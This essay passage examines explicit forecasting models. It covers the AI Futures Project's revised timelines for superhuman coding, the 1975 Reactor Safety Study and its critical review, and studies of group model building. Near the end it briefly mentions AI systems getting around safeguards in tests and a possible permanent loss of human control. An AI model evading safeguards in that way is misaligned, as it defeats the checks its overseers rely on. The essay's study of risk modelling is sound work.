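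In December the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a new model. With Lifland's inputs at their medians, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 on the old accelerating curve to December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year change roughly as follows:

| Reason | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches the superhuman-coder level | 2 years |
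| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. The authors said that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

Part of the first delay came from correcting a bug. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of software research by 1.1 today and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. Halfway there, the old model should have used 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that fixing this delayed their median by about nine months. titotal had criticised the same part of the model for a different reason. Running it backwards implied a much larger speed-up since 2022 than Jurkovic believed had occurred.

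The new model kept the accelerating curve as its default. Kokotajlo calculated that switching to a steady curve alone would delay his date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. If he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, the date became 2030. The assumption titotal had criticized could therefore still shift the forecast by years, as could the choice of which part of the trend to extend.

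### How far the authors moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists its authors' overall forecasts for AGI, which are not simply the model's output. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. For April 2026, the table subtracts the shift of about 1.5 years that the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.

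| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland attributed his July 2025 forecast revision to corrections to the model and to evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. His November revision followed early results from the new model. In December 2025 he added about a year and a half to that model's date for full coding automation, mainly to account for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. His date for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

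Kokotajlo's reasons were more mixed. His median was 2027 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, mainly because the argument behind the second method convinced him. His August forecast followed a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and in November he said that events were moving somewhat slower than in the story. When the new model came out, it conflicted with his intuition that full coding automation was less than five years away. He mostly went with the model but still gave his intuition some weight. This is one of the clearest records of explicit modeling changing a model builder's mind more than once.

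The forecasts moved the other way in 2026. By April, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested systems had continued the fast trend in time horizons, so both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which was a judgment about what the data meant rather than something METR had measured.

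### Where Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree

When a reader asked what explained the gap between the two men, Lifland answered by putting his own inputs into Kokotajlo's version of the model, one at a time. The AI Futures Project published his figures for full coding automation in the comments on its April update:

| Inputs | Date |
|---|---|
| All of Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| Doubling time changed from 4 to 4.5 months | October 2028 |
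| Required time horizon also changed from 1 year to 125 years | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's | November 2029 |

Two inputs therefore account for the whole gap between their versions of the model, and the required time horizon accounts for most of it. Lifland traced the difference in time horizon to how reliable an AI would have to be and how to measure the length of a task that many people do in parallel. He said he didn't fully understand another part of Kokotajlo's reasoning. Outside the model, he thought the biggest difference was in gut feeling about where coding agents were heading.

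Baum and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison between Bostrom and Goertzel, but with numbers that neither man had supplied. Here both people chose their own inputs, and one of them checked the result. Their medians for AGI still moved further apart, from a gap of about three years in April 2025 to about four a year later. A reader of a later update asked whether they were mostly failing to persuade each other.

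Swapping inputs also requires people to accept the same model structure, and many critics of the AI 2027 group don't. In 2025 the group instead used discussion to look for common ground with Narayanan and Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* had set out a rival view. A discussion can cover questions that a timelines model has no input for, such as what governments should do, but it can't show how many months of a disagreement come from each assumption.

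In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project responded to the disputes over time horizons by adding two other ways of estimating the date to its model, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The group said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to full coding automation, and that people strongly disagreed about how fast the time-horizon trend would accelerate.

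Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation would mean an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Raising the final uplift to 32 adds only three or four months. By comparison, the two men's required time horizons differed by a factor of 125, which made a difference of 14 months.

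All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, though they acknowledged that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had seen results from a simplified uplift model before he chose his inputs. Overall, the authors' forecasts moved slightly earlier.

While preparing this update, the authors also found that they hadn't all been answering the same question. Some had been forecasting what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible, although the group's documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for other delays, such as government intervention. They agreed to assume no such delays from then on. They had not noticed this difference in more than a year of public modelling, even though it could affect every date they published.

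### The story and the model

The timelines model had little influence on the AI 2027 story. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Lifland said that the timelines forecast served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. They finished it late, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started writing. A separate forecast of how quickly AI would improve after automating coding did affect the spacing of events in the story.

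Lifland said the group chose a story partly because a wide audience finds it more real than an abstract argument. Within weeks, almost a million people had visited the website, and team members had spoken at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. titotal suspected that *AI 2027* spread because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous, and reported seeing people base life decisions on it.

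Much of the press coverage focused on the year in the title. The AI Futures Project says that when the new model came out, several newspapers wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. They had considered it one of the most likely years, but their medians were later. Some articles compared 2027 with the new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Several also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's inputs. The group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

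## Earlier evidence from reactor safety and group modelling

Explicit models of AI risk are about ten years old at most, so nobody knows yet what their numbers or insights will lead to. Two other kinds of modelling have longer records. Nuclear engineers have calculated the risk of reactor accidents from chains of events since the 1970s, and by 1963 consultants were involving managers in modelling their own problems. The reactor record shows what happened to a model after the regulator stopped trusting its overall risk estimate. Research on modelling with managers has compared groups that built a model with groups that only talked, which the AI projects never did.

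### How the Reactor Safety Study reached its number

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published an alarming estimate of the harm a major reactor accident could do, but it had no realistic probability to go with it. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a history from the agency that later took over reactor regulation, reports that some experts refused to give a probability because giving one would suggest that it could be worked out. A contractor who tried in the 1960s got between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. The commission found such low figures unbelievable and did not publish the work.

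When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see that work in 1970, the commission promised a new study instead. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led a team of more than 50 people, after warning that the results might be quite inaccurate. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the team's Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, in October 1975.

The team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next, depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree, like the one Barrett and Baum later drew for AI, works back from a failure to its possible causes. The team used fault trees to estimate the probabilities of the branches in the event trees.

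Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and either of two emergency pumps can then cool the reactor's core. If each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000 and the core melts once in 10 million years. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same maintenance mistake has disabled both pumps, the core melts about once in 900,000 years. The first model was right that a melt requires a burst pipe and two failed pumps, but its estimate of the risk was too low by a factor of 11. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single mistake a common-cause failure, and Soares's objection to multiplying Carlsmith's premises was partly about the same problem.

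The commission's press release gave the results with little sign of such doubts. Hendrie (1979), a later chairman of the commission, quoted it in a statement to Congress. According to the release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of being killed by a reactor accident, and nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

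### A sound method and an unreliable total

After a congressman complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the commission asked seven experts to review it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group, which included past critics and defenders of the study. The group reported its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

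The reviewers couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated". The team had too little data, couldn't quantify common-cause failures well, and had used some statistical methods that were wrong. The calculations were also so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to check them. The reviewers singled out the Executive Summary, the part most policymakers read, as a poor description of the report.

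Some defenders of the study accepted the main point. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the risk estimate was probably 12 times too high, which would mean reactors were safer than the study estimated. But it also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience had already established. The group thought the study was most useful for showing which kinds of accident mattered most. For example, it had traced the largest part of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a check valve problem, which had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. This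 practical change came from the risk model but didn't depend on its estimate of total risk.

The commission accepted the review in January 1979. The statement that Hendrie sent to Congress says that the commission did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as "reliable", and it withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary. It also supported wider use of the method. Together, the review and the commission's instructions to its staff set different conditions for different uses:

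| Use of the model | Condition |
|---|---|
| Estimating how likely a system is to fail | Enough data, and either a measure of the uncertainty or a deliberately cautious estimate |
| Comparing accidents or designs | Cases similar enough that gaps in the data don't spoil the comparison |
| Mapping how accidents could happen | A clear statement of what analysts don't know |

The staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They also had to attach the critical review and the new statement to every copy of the study they sent out. The press then simplified the retraction, much as the Executive Summary had simplified the study. Bartel quotes headlines from *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* that reported the loss of support but not the commission's approval of the method.

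### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the control panel indicated that the valve was closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and shut down pumps that the core needed.

Before the Reactor Safety Study, safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Rasmussen's team concluded that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances such as a pump stopping) contributed a lot to the risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research nor its regulation gave these findings enough weight. After the accident, government laboratories and the industry studied human error in much more depth.

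The study hadn't predicted the accident. It had examined a different make of reactor, and its trees didn't include operators misreading an instrument and so turning off necessary pumps. But it had identified small leaks as a possible cause of core damage, and correctly predicted that the containment building would hold most of what escaped from a damaged core.

This is good evidence that a model can produce a useful insight even when its overall estimate is in doubt. It is weaker evidence that people will act on the insight, because small leaks and human error got proper attention only after an accident. The study had also identified a loss of all alternating-current power as an important danger, but action on that took even longer, and the commission didn't issue a rule until 1988.

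The model's structure also had gaps. The reviewers weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded, and the model covered only plants running at full power. Seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables. Later analysts added fires, earthquakes, floods and other operating conditions to their models.

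The withdrawn total may not have been far off. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of five plants that drew on another 15 years of data. It had released two drafts for comment and review, and had changed the analysis substantially after the first. Bartel describes the final results as similar to the earlier ones, though they showed the plants to be somewhat safer. So the problem in 1979 was that nobody could tell how good the number was. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

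### Using the models without relying on them

Under the commission's older approach to safety, engineers listed the accidents they considered credible and designed the plant to withstand each one, with several layers of protection in case any layer failed. This didn't require calculated probabilities. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using risk models in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement the older approach. A 1998 guide explained how to use the models when deciding whether to change the terms of a plant's licence. A risk calculation could support a change, but the other safety requirements still applied.

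Critics thought the commission still trusted the calculations too much. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the commission made plant owners calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the work. It also said the calculations covered damage to the reactor core but left out the spent fuel stored nearby, and relied on optimistic assumptions about ageing equipment and workers' mistakes.

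The commission's advisory committee replied in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report* that ignoring the method's benefits would be a disservice to the country. But it admitted that the critic could see only summaries of the plants' results, and asked the commission to give the public better access to the models. In 2004 the commission issued a guide for judging whether a plant's risk model was technically good enough. After 25 years of official support for the method, people were still arguing about whether outsiders could check the inputs.

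### Drawing a model as a group

Reactor models are mostly the work of specialists. In group model building, the people who must make the decision build the model themselves, with help from a facilitator. They usually draw the causes of a problem as a network of arrows, including feedback loops, in which an effect influences its own cause. Some groups stop at the diagram, while others add equations and run simulations.

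Rouwette, Vennix and Felling (2009), in *On evaluating the performance of problem structuring methods*, describe a project at the Dutch transport ministry about the country's shrinking merchant fleet. The ministry's groups for ports, North Sea traffic and the fleet had very different goals, and at first their representatives were unwilling to support more subsidies for the fleet. Their model showed that the size of the fleet affected the other two areas in ways they hadn't expected, and all three groups then backed continued funding. No comparison group of officials discussed the subsidy without a model, so the model may not have caused this change. If it did, it achieved what builders of AI risk models hope for and also influenced a decision.

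Most of the evidence has this weakness. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom (2002), in *Group model building effectiveness*, reviewed 107 cases. An earlier version of the review, *Group Model Building* (Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, 1999), counted the outcomes of 81:

| Outcome | Cases where it happened | Cases where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gained insight | 67 | 4 |
| Communication improved | 31 | 1 |
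| Participants reached consensus | 27 or 37 | 3 |
| Participants felt committed to the results | 27 | 3 |
| Participants changed their behaviour | 21 | 1 |
| The organisation made changes | 33 | 3 |

The review gives a total of 37 for consensus, but its separate counts for two kinds of study add up to 27. The outcome is not reported for the remaining cases. About 64 of the projects dealt with real problems, and roughly half of those led to a change in the organisation. No AI risk model has a record like that, but successes may be overrepresented in the review because consultants have little reason to publish failures.

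The measurements were also poor. Sixty-seven of the 81 were case studies that described the results in words. Of the 14 that used numbers, 12 relied on questionnaires that participants filled in afterwards. People who have spent days on a model may want to believe they learned something, and both client and consultant can save face by playing down a failure. In 1997, Akkermans and Vennix wrote that there was little evidence on whether the method worked beyond anecdotes and consultants' assurances.

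Only two studies measured insight and consensus objectively. Both found that insight increased significantly. One found no significant increase in consensus, and the other found more consensus on goals but not on the strategies for reaching them. Similarly, participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk could describe each other's arguments well, but their forecasts stayed far apart.

### Did the model do better than discussion?

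Later researchers have used stronger designs. In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016) found at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, including controlled experiments. Follow-up evaluations of the workshops discussed in *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building* (Scott, Cavana and Cameron, 2014) suggested a lasting change in how participants understood the problem. But in their 2016 review, Scott, Cavana and Cameron still called for more objective measures to supplement surveys.

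Two studies that directly compared group modelling with ordinary discussion reached different conclusions. In *Group Model Building Wins*, Dwyer and Stave (2008) followed two teams that worked on urban growth in Las Vegas over the same two years. One team built a model and the other had a conventional facilitator. Dwyer and Stave concluded that the modelling process was clearly valuable. They studied a real problem over a long period and used both transcripts and interviews. But they had only one team of each kind, so differences between the members or the facilitators could explain the result.

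The other comparison, *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* (McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2009), is much closer to a fair test, which no AI risk model has had. The researchers divided 130 students into 26 groups of five and gave every group an hour to solve the same business problem. Thirteen groups built a diagram with a facilitator, while the other 13 had a student chair the discussion. Afterwards the students rated the meeting, and the researchers ran each group's decision through a simulation to see how much money it would make.

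Building a model made no significant difference to the students' reported shared understanding, exchange of views or commitment, or to the profitability of their decisions. Students whose facilitator had moderate experience were more satisfied than those with a near-beginner, and rated the meeting higher for clear reasoning and participation. However, there were only five facilitators, so these differences could reflect their personalities rather than their experience.

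The researchers called the paper work in progress and suggested several reasons why the method might have failed. An hour was probably too short, because the modelling groups had to learn an unfamiliar procedure and may have had little time left to compare options. Rouwette and colleagues tentatively estimate that participants need 13 to 18 hours to build a full quantitative model, though the students only had to draw a diagram. The problem may also have been simple enough to solve without a diagram, because it contained only one major feedback loop.

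Some practitioners reject this kind of test. Rouwette, Vennix and Felling report that Colin Eden, who developed a related method, believes experiments remove what matters most about a real situation and are "positively misleading rather than just inappropriate". Others reply that even complicated situations have regularities, and that without tests nobody can separate the effects of the method from the skill of the facilitator. The student experiment supports the second view on this point, since a reader of individual success stories could easily have credited the diagram with what a good facilitator did.

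### What carries over to AI risk

The history of reactor safety supports the old idea that models are for insight, not numbers, but that insight depended on failure data and a known plant layout. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, small incidents test parts of a risk model without a disaster, and engineers can inspect a plant to see which pipe feeds which pump. AI developers can count how often a system gets around a safeguard in a test, but there are no records for the later steps, such as how often a trillion-dollar disaster leads to a permanent loss of human control. People also disagree about the structure of AI risk models.

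By the commission's standards, a map like MTAIR's would be acceptable if it stated the limits of its builders' knowledge. A claim that one safety measure would reduce the risk more than another would be much harder to justify. Comparing two reactor designs can work even when the estimates of absolute risk are wrong, because some errors affect both designs equally and cancel. But if the guesses behind two AI safety measures are wrong for unrelated reasons, their errors won't cancel.

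This limit applies less to cruxes, because a crux depends partly on what people believe. You can learn where two people disagree without data on AI disasters, if they answer honestly and understand the question the same way. You would need such data to find out which of them is right.

Group model building is a closer match for the search for cruxes, but its participants usually work for the same organisation and have to agree on what to do. The Dutch officials had to decide on a subsidy, while the sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration had no joint decision to make and could finish the project without settling anything. One project in the 1999 review, on a broad and politically sensitive issue, failed to produce insight, commitment, better communication, consensus or any change in the organisation. Public debate about AI catastrophe is probably more like that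 project than the one on the Dutch fleet. A grant committee, or a company deciding whether to release an AI system, would be a better setting for a trial because its members have to choose one course of action.
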